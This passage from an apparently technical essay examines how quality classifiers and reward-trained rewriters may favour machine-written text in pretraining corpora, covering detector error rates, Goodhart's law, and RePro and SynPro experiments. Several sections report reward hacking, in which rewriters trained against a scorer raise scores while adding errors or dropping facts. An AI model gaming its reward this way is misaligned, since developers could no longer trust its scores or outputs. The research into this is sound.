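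The share also varies widely across the web. Visokay and colleagues put it at 32.8 per cent of pages only in English and 17.0 per cent of pages with no English. They also ranked domains by PageRank, a measure of how many well-linked sites link to a domain. Machine text appeared on 11.6 per cent of pages in the top group, a few hundred sites such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5 per cent of pages in the bottom group, which holds nine tenths of all domains.

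### How far to trust the detectors

Detectors miss some machine text and flag some human text. If a detector catches a share *s* of machine pages and wrongly flags a share *f* of human ones, then

*true share = (flagged share − f) ÷ (s − f)*.

Visokay and colleagues ran an open detection model from the company Pangram on every page. In their benchmarks, it caught about 72.5 per cent of fully machine-written English text and wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages. If it flags 27 per cent of such pages, the true share of machine-written pages is about 33 per cent. On pages that mix English with another language, it wrongly flagged 28.5 per cent. If a fifth of those pages contain machine text, about 60 per cent of its flags are mistakes, so an uncorrected count would be nearly useless there. On non-English text, it caught only 36.3 per cent of machine-written pages, in a benchmark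 that used text by models from 2023.

The team measured false alarms on 30 snapshots from before 2022, when almost nobody published machine text, so nearly every flag was an error. As a check, they ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 of those old pages, and it flagged two. For English pages they added Binoculars, which compares how predictable a text is to two language models and is not trained on labelled examples. Their statistical model lets error rates vary with language, length and type of site, and its final interval includes the uncertainty. The remaining known errors mostly make the estimate too low. For example, the two detectors tend to miss some of the same machine texts, and the model counts their agreement as stronger evidence of human writing.

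Pew Research Center published a much lower count in August 2026. The table gives the percentage of pages with machine text by domain type.

| Domain | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | Pew Research Center, period from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5 | 9.4 |
| .org | 14.6 | 4.6 |
| .edu | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| .gov | 5.8 | 0.8 |

Pew looked only at English pages and, as Visokay and colleagues point out, reported what one detector flagged without correcting for its errors. If that detector missed as much as the open Pangram model does, the .com figure would rise to about 13 per cent, and seven months of growth might add another five points. That still leaves about ten points unexplained. One possible reason is that Visokay and colleagues count pages that a model only edited, which the open Pangram detector is good at catching. It flagged 94 per cent of a set of essays that people had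 written with a model, while Binoculars flagged 34 per cent. Both counts find .com pages the most affected and .edu and .gov pages the least.

Counting whole sites gives lower figures again. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) classed 4.3 per cent of randomly sampled sites as mostly machine-written, and 10.1 per cent of sites that first appeared in a crawl in 2024 or 2025. The detector wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of sites from before ChatGPT, so false positives could account for about a quarter of the 4.3 per cent.

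Machine text makes up a larger share of new pages than of the web as a whole, because old pages stay online. According to Visokay and colleagues, the company Graphite found that the machine-written share of newly published English articles rose sharply, then stayed roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. The share across all pages can keep rising for years after the share among new pages levels off, as newer pages replace or outnumber older ones.

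### Whether filtering has raised the share

None of these studies reports the share of machine text in the same pages before and after a quality filter, and none gives a figure for FineWeb or FineWeb-Edu. The evidence for the third of the four claims, that thresholds tilt corpora toward machine text, is therefore limited to arithmetic and to rewrites that researchers made for the purpose. The largest shares of machine text in published corpora come from text that developers added on purpose, such as the rewritten pages in Nemotron-CC.

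The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison of a filter comes from web search. The researchers who sampled sites at random also searched Bing for 2,000 WikiHow titles and examined the sites in the top 20 results. Of these sites, 9.84 per cent were mostly machine-written, compared with 4.3 per cent in the random sample, which makes the odds 2.4 times as high. They found no sign that Bing ranked machine-written sites lower. But how-to questions attract sites that publish advice in bulk, and this alone could produce the difference. The comparison therefore shows that selection can raise the share of machine-written sites, but not that a preference for machine-written text caused the increase.

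Subject matter can also push the other way. Machine text is most common on commercial sites and rare on university and government ones, where an educational filter presumably keeps a larger share of pages. Suppose that half the pool is commercial pages, 30 per cent of them machine text, and half is institutional pages, 10 per cent of them machine text, so that the pool is 20 per cent machine text. Suppose the filter passes 5 per cent of human commercial pages and 15 per cent of human institutional pages, and passes machine pages 1.2 times as often as human ones in both groups. The machine share then falls to 17.5 per cent, even though the filter favours machine text in both groups, because it removes more of the commercial pages, where machine text is more common. A change in the overall share, in either direction, therefore does not show whether a filter favours machine text.

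Detector errors make it harder to compare the share of machine text before and after filtering. Scorers tend to reward predictable prose, and the detector Binoculars flags text partly because it is predictable, so a filter may well keep a larger share of the human pages that Binoculars wrongly flags than of other human pages. The flagged share would then rise after filtering even in a crawl with no machine text. A researcher could correct for this by also filtering a snapshot from before 2022 and measuring the false alarms among the pages that survive.

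### SYNTH and the Propella-1 scores

The same problem arises with scores for whole corpora. *It's All Training* (2026), by the AI company Pleias and its academic partners, describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that language models generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Each document consists mostly of a question, written-out reasoning and an answer. The paper compares SYNTH with other open corpora using scores from Propella-1, a family of small language models that label documents on 18 properties, including writing quality, educational value and safety.

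Propella-1 scored SYNTH highest on quality and value in a comparison that included Nemotron-CC, the Wikipedia collection FineWiki and several large web corpora. SYNTH's lead was widest on reasoning and educational value. On integrity and safety, SYNTH and FineWiki tied near the top of the scale. Neither could score much higher, so the tie is not evidence for or against a preference.

The Pleias team wanted to rule out that Propella-1 simply favours encyclopedic style, so they scored 100 English documents from each of six corpora with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. They averaged the scores of up to four 512-token passages per document so that the result did not depend only on the opening.

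| Corpus | Contents | Mean score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | Machine text from Wikipedia articles | 2.23 | 2.10–2.35 |
| Nemotron-CC | Its high-quality part | 1.72 | 1.56–1.88 |
| FineWiki | Wikipedia articles | 1.64 | 1.49–1.79 |
| Common Corpus | Openly licensed text | 1.49 | 1.36–1.62 |
| FinePDFs | Text from PDF files | 1.34 | 1.19–1.49 |
| FineWeb | Web pages after rule-based filters | 1.21 | 1.09–1.33 |

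The team notes that the order matches Propella-1's ranking on educational value, and that the classifier did not favour FineWiki, the most encyclopedic corpus. This is fair evidence that encyclopedic style alone does not explain SYNTH's lead. It is little evidence about the effect of machine style, since SYNTH, which a language model wrote, came first by half a point. SYNTH and FineWiki both derive from Wikipedia, yet SYNTH scored 0.59 higher, about twice the rise that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz measured. Part of that difference surely comes from content, because SYNTH's source articles are mostly ones that Wikipedia's editors consider most important, while FineWiki also includes the rest. Nemotron-CC's second place is partly circular, because two of the three classifiers that ranked its pages were trained on the same 460,000 web pages as the classifier used here.

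A one-point gap in average score can produce a large difference in how many documents pass a threshold. The published intervals imply a standard deviation of about 0.6 for both SYNTH and FineWeb. If scores were normally distributed, a third of SYNTH documents would reach a threshold of 3, compared with 2 per cent of FineWeb pages. Real scores have a longer upper tail, and the classifier kept 7.5 per cent of pages in Hugging Face's test, so SYNTH documents might pass between 4 and 20 times as often. At those rates, an even mixture of the two would be at least four fifths synthetic after filtering.

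### Whether the second check was independent

The Pleias team calls the FineWeb-Edu scores a second, independent evaluation. Two evaluations are usefully independent if errors in one don't help predict errors in the other. The FineWeb-Edu classifier learned from grades given by Llama 3 70B, so their independence depends on how Propella-1 learned to score.

In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained three of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, to reproduce labels that several frontier language models had assigned under a rubric of about 8,000 words. People labelled only a small set of documents, mostly ones that the commercial models had refused to process. The team compared its models' labels on 3,000 documents with those of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the largest Propella-1 model reached an agreement score of 0.779. No human graders took part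 in that test. Idahl and colleagues say that their models and Gemini 3 Pro may share biases that human evaluation would reveal, and they cite the finding that language-model judges favour text resembling their own.

The two scorers differ in their judges, rubrics and design, so their agreement makes it less likely that SYNTH's lead comes from a quirk of one judge or one prompt. It can't exclude a preference that language models share, because language models supplied nearly all the labels for both. SYNTH and Propella-1 may also be linked through Gemini. The Pleias team trained SYNTH's generators on examples from 81,264 calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Idahl and colleagues measured Propella-1 against a later Gemini model. They do not name the models that produced Propella-1's training labels, so readers cannot tell whether Gemini was one of them.

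The rubric is a further reason for caution, because for educational value and reasoning it includes counts of cues in wording and structure per thousand tokens. SYNTH's reasoning passages are full of explicit markers of logical steps and certainty, which would raise these counts. The Pleias team accepts that the reasoning score partly reflects these passages but maintains that the lead in educational value does not depend on them.

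Visokay and colleagues tested whether their detectors made independent errors. Among 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, 5,278 were flagged by both the open Pangram model and Binoculars, compared with the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. They left Pangram's commercial detector out of their estimate because it tended to miss the same texts as the company's open one. They could test for independence because they knew the pages were human-written. Nobody has a comparable set of documents with known educational value, and the closest substitute would be careful human grades for a sample of SYNTH and FineWiki.

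### What the filter removes

Idahl and colleagues, describing the FineWeb-Edu analysis, report that the filter favours pages on education, history and science and removes pages on entertainment, business and travel. They add that closely reasoned legal analysis and technical specifications may score low because they are not obviously educational. Under the bell curve above, if a subject's average score is 0.3 lower than that of other pages, 3.8 per cent of its pages pass at a threshold of 3 instead of 7.4 per cent, so it loses about half its share. At a threshold of 4, it loses almost two thirds.

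The evidence on fiction and informal writing is indirect, because none of these studies counts how much of either the filter removes. A short story or a chat between friends seldom earns points under the FineWeb-Edu rubric, and the haiku invitation and tea review that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz printed both scored below 1 in their original form. Idahl and colleagues have published labels for more than three billion documents, with categories for creative writing, conversation and reviews, which could supply a count. But the English web text in that release comes only from the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC, so it lacks the unfiltered pages needed for a comparison.

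The filter does not reliably remove the text developers most want removed. Idahl and colleagues examined 10,000 documents from each of Nemotron-CC's five quality levels and found that the high-quality level still contained heavy marketing, thin content and incomplete pages. A filter can also miss good human sources. Propella-1 rated 7.4 per cent of German documents from PDF files as highly educational, compared with 0.6 per cent of German web pages, but the FineWeb-Edu classifier scored English PDFs barely above ordinary web pages. Because the languages differ, this is only weak evidence that the classifier undervalues reports and papers.

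The informal human writing most at risk is probably on the kinds of sites where machine text has spread fastest. Visokay and colleagues found that the two least-linked groups of domains had 70.5 per cent of pages but accounted for 78.8 per cent of the growth in machine text since the end of 2021. These are the sites of small firms, clubs and private people, such as a Swedish rabbit breeder and a French roofing contractor. If one roofer writes his own page on blocked gutters and another uses a chatbot, a classifier that gives textbook prose high scores is more likely to keep the chatbot's page.

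## When rewriters are selected or trained to please a scorer

A filter selects among existing pages without changing their wording. The wording changes when a developer generates several versions of a page and keeps the highest-scoring one, or trains a rewriter until its output scores well. Some of these changes will improve the text, and others will exploit the scorer's bias. The proportions depend on how strongly the developer optimizes for the score and on whether anything else constrains the rewriter.

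### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of artificial agents, lists four mechanisms behind it, following Manheim and Garrabrant (2018). In the regressional form, the measure tracks the goal imperfectly, so the top scorers are usually not quite as good as their scores suggest. For example, a basketball team that drafts players on height alone gets some who play badly. In the extremal form, the link between measure and goal breaks down in cases far from the ordinary, and it is hard to predict where. In the adversarial form, somebody games the measure on purpose. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that people could reword pages to get their message past a quality filter and into training data.

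The regressional form has an exact formula. Suppose a text's score is *S = Q + B*, where *Q* is its true quality and *B* is a bias term unrelated to quality, and both follow bell curves. The expected quality of a text with score *s* is then

*E[Q | S = s] = mean of Q + (s − mean of S) × Var(Q) ÷ (Var(Q) + Var(B))*,

where the variance Var is the square of the standard deviation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives this formula for reward models, the scorers that developers use when they train chatbots on human preferences.

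Suppose a rewrite scores 2 points above the average. If bias has half the standard deviation of quality, its variance is a quarter as large, so quality accounts for 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%, of the score's variance and 1.6 of the 2 points. If the two have equal standard deviations, quality accounts for 1.0 point. If bias has twice the standard deviation of quality, quality accounts for only 0.4 points.

In all three cases a higher score still means better text on average, so selection wastes some effort but does no harm. The paper that introduced the formula notes that under these assumptions true quality must always rise with the score. In its experiments, quality rose and then fell as optimisation went on, so another factor also contributed.

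One assumption that could fail for rewrites is that bias and quality are unrelated. The edits that make a page smoother may also strip out its detail, and then bias goes up as quality goes down. If *c* is the covariance of the two, which is negative in this case, the real share of a high score becomes

*(Var(Q) + c) ÷ (Var(Q) + Var(B) + 2c)*.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that pushing up the score still improves quality as long as quality varies more than bias. Otherwise it may not. For example, if quality has a variance of 1, bias has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, expected quality falls by 0.25 points for each point of score, so a rewrite that scores 2 points above average is expected to be half a point worse than average.

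A score is also less informative among the texts it ranks highest. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the correlation between measure and goal can fall to about zero or turn negative among the top scorers. It drops even under the favourable bell-curve assumptions. If bias varies half as much as quality, the correlation is 0.89 over all texts but 0.64 within the top tenth. If they vary equally, it falls from 0.71 to 0.38. A developer who has already kept the top tenth therefore gains less by ranking those texts on the same score again.

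### From filtering to reinforcement learning

The mildest loop is a filter on rewrites, such as ReWire's, which keeps the top-scoring tenth. This is strict, since the top tenth of a bell curve averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. But each rewrite came from a different page, and a chemistry lesson and a celebrity gallery differ greatly in what they can teach. The rewrites therefore vary a lot in quality, and much of the difference the filter selects for can be real.

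A scorer that is quite trustworthy for choosing between pages could be nearly useless for choosing the best of several rewrites of one page, even if the cut is less strict. The rewrites have nearly the same content, so their quality varies little, but their wording can vary a lot. Suppose that among the rewrites of one page quality has a standard deviation of 0.2 and bias one of 0.4. Quality then accounts for a fifth of the variance in scores (0.04 ÷ 0.20). The best of eight such rewrites would score about 0.64 points above their average, but only 0.13 of that would reflect better quality.

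In self-refinement, one model writes a text, judges it and revises it. A model that has learned a wrong date won't flag it, so the revisions address what the model can detect, such as problems with tone and organisation. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes an earlier study in which one model repeatedly judged another's output, and the scores could keep rising while the true quality fell. No parameters change in such a loop, so the writer adapts only through the feedback in its prompt. ReWire's prompt includes a mild, single-pass form of self-refinement. It has Llama 3.3 70B check its own progress and then write a version with better formatting, readability and coherence.

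Reinforcement learning applies the most pressure, because it changes the rewriter's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. It then repeats this with outputs from the changed model, for hundreds or thousands of steps. The rewriter can end up producing text that it would almost never have written at the start and that is unlike anything the scorer learned from. The extremal form of Goodhart's law applies to such text.

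Guerreiro (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, used a reward model to train models for clinical counselling and creative writing. When the reward model supplied the only signal, its score rose throughout training, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. The patterns that the reward model favoured spread to most responses and even appeared in the models' reasoning, which it did not explicitly score. To counter this, Guerreiro had a language model read samples of the output during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. With these penalties, training could go on for longer and gave better results.

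*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives examples of such habits. Qwen3 4B's repetition score on creative writing rose from 11.5 to 13.6 after training on rubric grades. The team's own method, which has models compare outputs in pairs and makes the task harder in stages, lowered it to 7.5. Some models that learned directly from their own verdicts began to insert foreign tokens into their stories. One story printed in the paper has a run of stray symbols in the middle of its opening sentence. Neither study concerns training corpora, but training a rewriter on a quality score sets up the same process.

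### How RePro trains a rewriter

*RePro*, by Zichun Yu and Chenyan Xiong of Carnegie Mellon University, appeared at the ICML conference in 2026 and is a detailed test of this strongest loop on pretraining text. The team started from 72 billion tokens of web text that had passed rule-based filters but no classifier. The rewriter was either OLMo2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, or Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. For each training page it wrote eight versions, and the algorithm, called GRPO, made the versions that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The reward for turning page *x* into rewrite *x′* was

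*reward = 3 × [D(x′) − D(x)] + M + F + L*.

Here *D* is the overall quality score, from 1 to 5, given by DataMan, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that also rates text on 13 criteria such as coherence and topic focus. The other three terms measure faithfulness, and each is 1 if the rewrite passes and 0 if it fails. For *M*, the rewrite must score at least 0.65 on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning by comparing the rewrite with the page word by word, using a language model's internal representations. For *F*, a judge model, Qwen3 4B, must find that the rewrite kept the page's formatting. For *L*, the rewrite must be at most 1.25 times as long as the page.

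Quality has a large weight. A rewrite that raises the DataMan score from 3 to 5 earns 6 points, and would lose only 3 by failing every faithfulness test. The tests are also fairly loose. About two thirds of the rewrites the team produced by plain prompting already reached the similarity threshold, and the length test penalises additions but not cuts. The team also tried quality weights of 1 and 6 instead of 3, and found similar training curves, though faithfulness fluctuated more at higher weights.

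The method worked as measured by its own rewards. DataMan gave its top score to 20 per cent of the original pages, 25 per cent of the rewrites from prompting and 60 per cent of the rewrites by the trained Qwen3 4B. The trained model's rewrites also stayed closer to their sources than the prompted ones did, with an average similarity of 0.75 against 0.69, though similarity was one of the rewards used in training.

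When the team removed the three faithfulness rewards, the DataMan reward climbed quickly to a high value and the other three measures fell sharply. The team then trained models of 400 million parameters on text from each rewriter, mixed equally with original pages, and gave them 22 tests. The table shows the average result, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Training text | Average test result |
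|---|---|
| Organic text only | 0.189 |
| Organic text and rewrites by plain prompting | 0.198 |
| Organic text and rewrites trained on the quality reward alone | 0.195 |
| Organic text and rewrites trained on all four rewards | 0.217 |

The rewriter trained mainly to raise the score produced worse training text than the same model did with only a prompt. This is a small example of a Goodhart loop, in which selection or training raises a score until it no longer tracks what it was meant to measure. The mixture still beat organic text, but about four fifths of the full method's gain had disappeared.

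The difference between 0.195 and 0.198 is small, and the team was unable to repeat the whole pipeline with other random seeds. Three runs on different samples of organic text gave nearly identical results, but they do not measure how much the rewriters' results vary. Prompting with other sampling settings gave between 0.197 and 0.200, so the rewriter without faithfulness rewards, at 0.195, falls just below that range. It is safer to conclude that this rewriter did no better than prompting. The full method's advantage of about 0.02 is much too large for these variations to explain.

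One example the team printed shows what went wrong. The rewriter without faithfulness rewards turned a web page with five facts about Gallipoli, including the number of dead from each Allied country, into four paragraphs on strategy, terrain and national identity. The rewrite dates the start of the operation to 19 May 1915, but the landings began on 25 April, the date it gives for ANZAC Day, the annual commemoration. To a scorer that sees only the rewrite, the text is just longer, more orderly and more like an encyclopedia.

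The full method's version keeps all five death figures, and the team describes it as strictly adhering to the original. But it adds that the Allies withdrew "despite initial advances", which is not in the source, and it turns the bulleted list into separate sentences. These changes are small, but the rewards allow changes of this kind.

The rewrites also scored higher on all 13 of DataMan's separate criteria, although the reward used only the overall score. The gain on one criterion, the novelty of a page's knowledge, was small, and the share of top marks stayed low, but a rewrite that adds nothing should not score higher on novelty. Perhaps removing the clutter made the content easier to rate accurately. Otherwise, better writing raised a rating that should not depend on it.

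### Whether the DCLM classifier is an independent check

The team checked its rewrites with the classifier from DCLM. The top tenth of the rewritten pages scored above 0.2, while the best rival method's cutoff was about 0.03. The classifier would have rejected the original versions of 63.5 per cent of the high-scoring rewrites, compared with 31 per cent for plain prompting. The team argues that these gains cannot come from overfitting to DataMan, because the rewriter never trained on the DCLM score.

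This is right in a narrow sense. DataMan is a language model that rates text on many criteria, while the DCLM classifier counts words and word pairs, so a trick that exploits a quirk in one is unlikely to work on the other. The two also rate ordinary web pages differently. When the team filtered organic text with each and trained models of 1.4 billion parameters, the DCLM classifier's selection gave 0.286, DataMan's gave 0.256, and a random selection gave 0.250.

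However, that comparison casts doubt on DataMan as a measure of quality. If the organic pages it rates highest train models barely better than random ones, a rise from 20 to 60 per cent in top-rated text is weak evidence of better training text. The team itself concludes that the best filter and the best reward need not be the same scorer. This fits the selection formula, since a filter compares different pages and the reward compares versions of one page. DataMan may well detect clutter and bad grammar, which differ between versions, but not which subjects are most useful for training.

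The independence claim fails in a broader sense if both scorers favour the same kind of prose. The DCLM classifier was trained partly on answers that GPT models wrote, so it scores orderly explanatory text higher for reasons unrelated to DataMan. If a rewriter learned to raise its DataMan scores by writing that way, its classifier scores would rise too, and the second score would repeat the first one's error. Several scorers can share such a preference, as did the three that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested, though the DCLM classifier was not among them.

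*DataMan* (2025) partly rules out one possible common cause, how predictable the text is to a language model. It compares its ratings with Llama 2 7B's perplexity on 30 billion tokens of training text, and perplexity was a poor substitute for any of the criteria. DataMan's ratings therefore measure more than perplexity across organic pages, but perplexity could still affect its choice between two versions of the same page.

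The appendix of *RePro* contains the best evidence against using the classifier as a check. The team trained another rewriter with the DCLM score as its quality reward. The score soon rose to a high level and stayed there, because the rewriter had adopted an academic tone that suits a classifier based on word pairs. Its version of the Gallipoli page begins "The text outlines five significant facts" and promises a detailed account of the casualties, but gives no numbers. It also mentions heavy losses "on both sides", although the source lists only Allied dead. Because text like this raises the score, a high score does not show that the content of other rewrites is reliable.

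The main rewriter was not optimised for that score, so its gains on the classifier are more credible than this rewriter's. Even so, one printed example rises from the 5th to the 98th percentile on the DCLM score with little change in substance. It is a programming question from a job interview, with a hesitant but correct answer from a user. The rewrite removes the invitations to comment, states the same answer confidently and labels the parts "Question" and "Answer". The tidying justifies some of the rise, but a good part of it probably comes from the classifier's known bias towards question-and-answer form.

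The team also used the classifier to pick which rewrites entered the training mixture, so the models were trained on rewrites it had scored highly. The trained models' test results are the only evidence that does not come from the scorers, and they are the reason to believe that the full method improved the text.

### Rewarding usefulness to the model in training

*RePro* tried replacing the DataMan score with data influence, which estimates how much a text would help a particular model on a reference task. This reward is tied directly to training, so it should be harder to game than a quality score. However, it stayed low and then fell to zero because the rewriter had switched to copying its sources. The team thinks the signal was too fine-grained for the rewriter to learn from alone.

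The same two researchers later made it work as one reward among several. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, introduce SynPro, a method for developers who have run out of organic text. It rephrases each page and also turns it into questions and answers. When the model in training stops improving, SynPro retrains the rewriters against that model's current state, produces new text and continues, and in their experiments it needed three such rounds. The influence of a new text *x* is

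*influence(x) = L(x | M) − L(x | M′)*,

where *L* is the error in predicting the text, *M* is the current model and *M′* is the same model after a little more training on a reference set. If practice on the reference tasks makes the new text easier to predict, then practice on the new text should also make the reference tasks easier. For small training steps the two effects are about equal, because both depend on how far the two texts push the model's parameters in the same direction. Scoring a candidate text this way takes only two readings of it, with no separate training run.

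The reward gives influence a weight of 3, and quality and faithfulness a weight of 1 each. Quality is again the DataMan score. For rephrased pages, faithfulness uses the three tests from *RePro*, but a rewrite must now pass all of them to get any credit. For questions and answers, Yu and Xiong trained Qwen3 1.7B on 10,000 labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge whether the answers follow from the page.

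The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, on nine tests for models of 400 million parameters that had access to only 0.8 billion tokens of organic text.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Repeating the organic text | 46.8 |
| Rewrites from the *RePro* method | 47.9 |
| SynPro | 50.3 |
| SynPro without the quality reward | 47.9 |
| SynPro without the influence reward | 49.1 |
| SynPro without the faithfulness reward | 48.5 |
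| SynPro's prompts without any reinforcement learning | 48.5 |
| 48 billion tokens of different organic text | 51.2 |

Without the faithfulness reward, reinforcement learning gained nothing over prompting, just as in the earlier experiment. The rewriter had the influence reward this time, but that signal from the model in training did not make up for the lack of a reward tying the rewrite to its source. Removing the quality score hurt results more than removing either of the other rewards, which is fair evidence that a biased scorer can improve training text as long as other rewards counteract its bias.

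The influence reward is still a proxy. It uses FLAN, a collection of instruction tasks, as its reference set, so it favours text that helps with such tasks, and question-and-answer text resembles them in form. Over the rounds, the share of factual questions rose from 45 to 54 per cent. Yu and Xiong interpret this as the rewriter filling gaps in the model's knowledge, but the reward may simply favour factual questions because they help with FLAN tasks. However, larger SynPro models also predicted ordinary web text better than models trained by repetition, so the benefit extended beyond FLAN's format.

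Some of the faithfulness results depend on the scorer that the rewriter was trained against. The Qwen judge, which had supplied the reward, rated 96.1 per cent of SynPro's questions and answers faithful, compared with 34.8 per cent for the untrained rewriter. As an independent check, Yu and Xiong counted how many of the names in each source reappeared in the reformatted text. SynPro kept more than four fifths of the names in 76 per cent of its texts, against 62 per cent for the untrained rewriter. The two measures are not on the same scale, and faithful questions need not mention every name. Still, SynPro's advantage was 61 points on the reward's own judge and 14 on the independent measure, which suggests that the judge's figure overstates the improvement. The evidence for the rephrased pages is stronger, because a similarity measure that had no part in the reward also placed SynPro's closest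 to the originals.

### One model family on both sides

Several published pipelines have, in some form, a writer and a judge from the same model family.

| Pipeline | Writer | Model that judges the text or trains a scorer | Shared family |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RePro*, one version | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 4B, for formatting | Qwen |
| Nemotron-CC | Mistral NeMo 12B | Mixtral 8x22B, behind one of three classifiers | Mistral |
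| GneissWeb's classifier | Mixtral 8x7B, for most good examples | Mixtral 8x22B, for the other grades | Mistral |
| FineInstructions | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama |
| SynPro | OLMo2 1B | Qwen3 1.7B, for faithfulness | None in these roles |

The overlap between scorer and rewriter is most direct in *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026), which turns web pages into pairs of instructions and answers. Patel and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B as a cheaper writer on about 100,000 examples written by Llama 3.3 70B. The larger model then judged the smaller one's output until it had approved about 100,000 new examples, on which they trained the final writer. The larger model therefore influenced the writer through both the examples it wrote and those it approved. Patel and colleagues limited the effect of any shared preference by requiring at least 80 per cent of each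 answer to be text copied from the page. They also filtered the final output with a separate small model, Flow Judge, and kept pairs that scored 4 or more out of 5.

Of the experiments here, only those in *RePro* compare a rewriter from the judge's family with one from another family. The judge was a Qwen model, and the OLMo rewriter did about as well as the Qwen rewriter at every size of trained model, with results of 0.217 for both at 400 million parameters, 0.297 against 0.299 at 1.4 billion, and 0.367 against 0.363 at 2.8 billion. Sharing a family with the judge brought no visible advantage. But the test is weak, because the Qwen judge only decided whether the formatting had changed, which leaves little room for a preference in prose. DataMan carried much more weight in the reward, and the team gives its size but not the model it derives from.

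Family overlap should matter less in reinforcement learning than in a filter. Suppose a judge gives every text by its own family an extra 0.2 points. During training, the algorithm compares eight rewrites by the same writer, so the extra 0.2 raises each score and the group's average equally and has no effect. A preference steers the rewriter only if it varies from one rewrite to the next, for example if the judge gives more to versions with a certain kind of opening sentence. Both constant and varying preferences can affect a filter that ranks organic pages and rewrites together, because there the extra 0.2 lifts every rewrite past some of the organic pages.

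Overlap could do more damage through falsehoods that both models have learned. If a rewriter adds a wrong date to a page, a related judge may be more likely to miss it than an unrelated one. A judge that compares the rewrite with its source, as in FineInstructions and SynPro, can detect that the date was added even if it has learned the same error. But a judge that reads only the rewrite, like DataMan or the one behind FineWeb-Edu, can check the date only against its own knowledge.

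### Drift across generations

Models trained on these corpora may later rewrite and score text themselves, as Su and colleagues intend with the flywheel they describe for Nemotron-CC. If a corpus leans towards polished machine prose, such prose becomes more predictable to a model trained on it, and judges tend to favour predictable text. The model's scores could then tilt the next corpus a little further towards machine prose.

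How fast this happens depends on whether the selected text returns to the pool. With the pass-rate ratio of 1.8 from the bell-curve example, one round of filtering raises the machine share from 10 to about 17 per cent. If each filtered corpus became the next pool, two more rounds would raise the share to about 26 and then 39 per cent. But developers who filter the same crawl again start from 10 per cent each time, so the share grows only if the scorer's preference strengthens. The real web is somewhere in between, since publishers add new machine text and old pages stay online.

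A related danger is model collapse, the loss of quality and variety when models train on earlier models' output. Yu and Xiong review the main results, as does *RePro*. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Nature* that models degenerated quickly when each generation trained on its predecessor's text. Rare content disappears first, because a model produces it less often than it occurs in its training data. Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) explained the decline as a loss of knowledge about this rare content.

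Rewriting from sources differs from those experiments because each rewrite starts from a page that people may have written. SynPro's results suggest that this helps keep the text varied. When Yu and Xiong grouped 500 rephrased pages by meaning, 99.2 per cent of SynPro's fell into the same group as their originals, compared with 42.2 per cent of the untrained rewriter's. They also measured how well a trained model could predict the text. By this measure, SynPro's range was closer to that of the originals than the untrained rewriter's, which was narrower and lacked the most surprising pages. SynPro's output was still less varied than the organic pages, and Yu and Xiong suggest that something in machine writing itself may narrow the range.

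They also ran a version of the loop in which the model supplies its own training text. They took the 400-million-parameter model that had trained by repetition, taught it to follow instructions and used it instead of OLMo as the starting point for the rewriter. The resulting model averaged 49.8 per cent on the nine tests, compared with 50.3 per cent with the OLMo rewriter and 46.8 per cent from repetition. In another test, they discarded the synthetic text of earlier rounds and trained only on the latest, and the average fell from 50.3 to 49.3 per cent.

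So a closed loop need not degrade quickly if each round starts from the same organic pages. But only the rewriter changed in these tests, while DataMan and the Qwen judges stayed the same, so the experiments don't show what happens when the scorers come from the same line of models as the text. Drift of that kind would be hard to detect from inside the loop, because a scorer trained on a skewed corpus would treat the skewed prose as normal. The average score could keep rising with each new corpus while the range of the text narrowed.

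## Whether higher-scoring text trains better models

A developer filters a corpus to get text that trains a good model. If polished machine text trains better models than the human pages it came from, a scorer that ranks it higher is correct, and the preference gap reflects merit. This defence requires both that machine text trains better models and that scores rise with training value, so that a filter keeps the text that helps most. Experiments by DatologyAI and Hugging Face support the first point well, but the evidence for the second is much weaker.

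### Rewrites that beat their sources

*Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* introduces BeyondWeb, DatologyAI's method of rewriting web pages in many formats and styles. The team trained models of three sizes on mixtures of 60 per cent RedPajama (a web corpus with very little filtering) and 40 per cent synthetic text. The table gives their average accuracy on 14 tests, in per cent.

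| Training text | 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 180 billion tokens | 8 billion parameters, 180 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama alone | 50.7 | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| With Cosmopedia | 52.2 | 55.8 | 58.6 |
| With Nemotron-CC's best rewrites | 54.3 | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| With BeyondWeb | 57.4 | 60.8 | 63.7 |

Models trained on BeyondWeb lead those trained on RedPajama by about seven points at every model size. But RedPajama is a weak baseline because its organic text had hardly been filtered, whereas BeyondWeb rewrote a selected, high-quality part of DCLM. Some of the lead therefore probably comes from better source pages.

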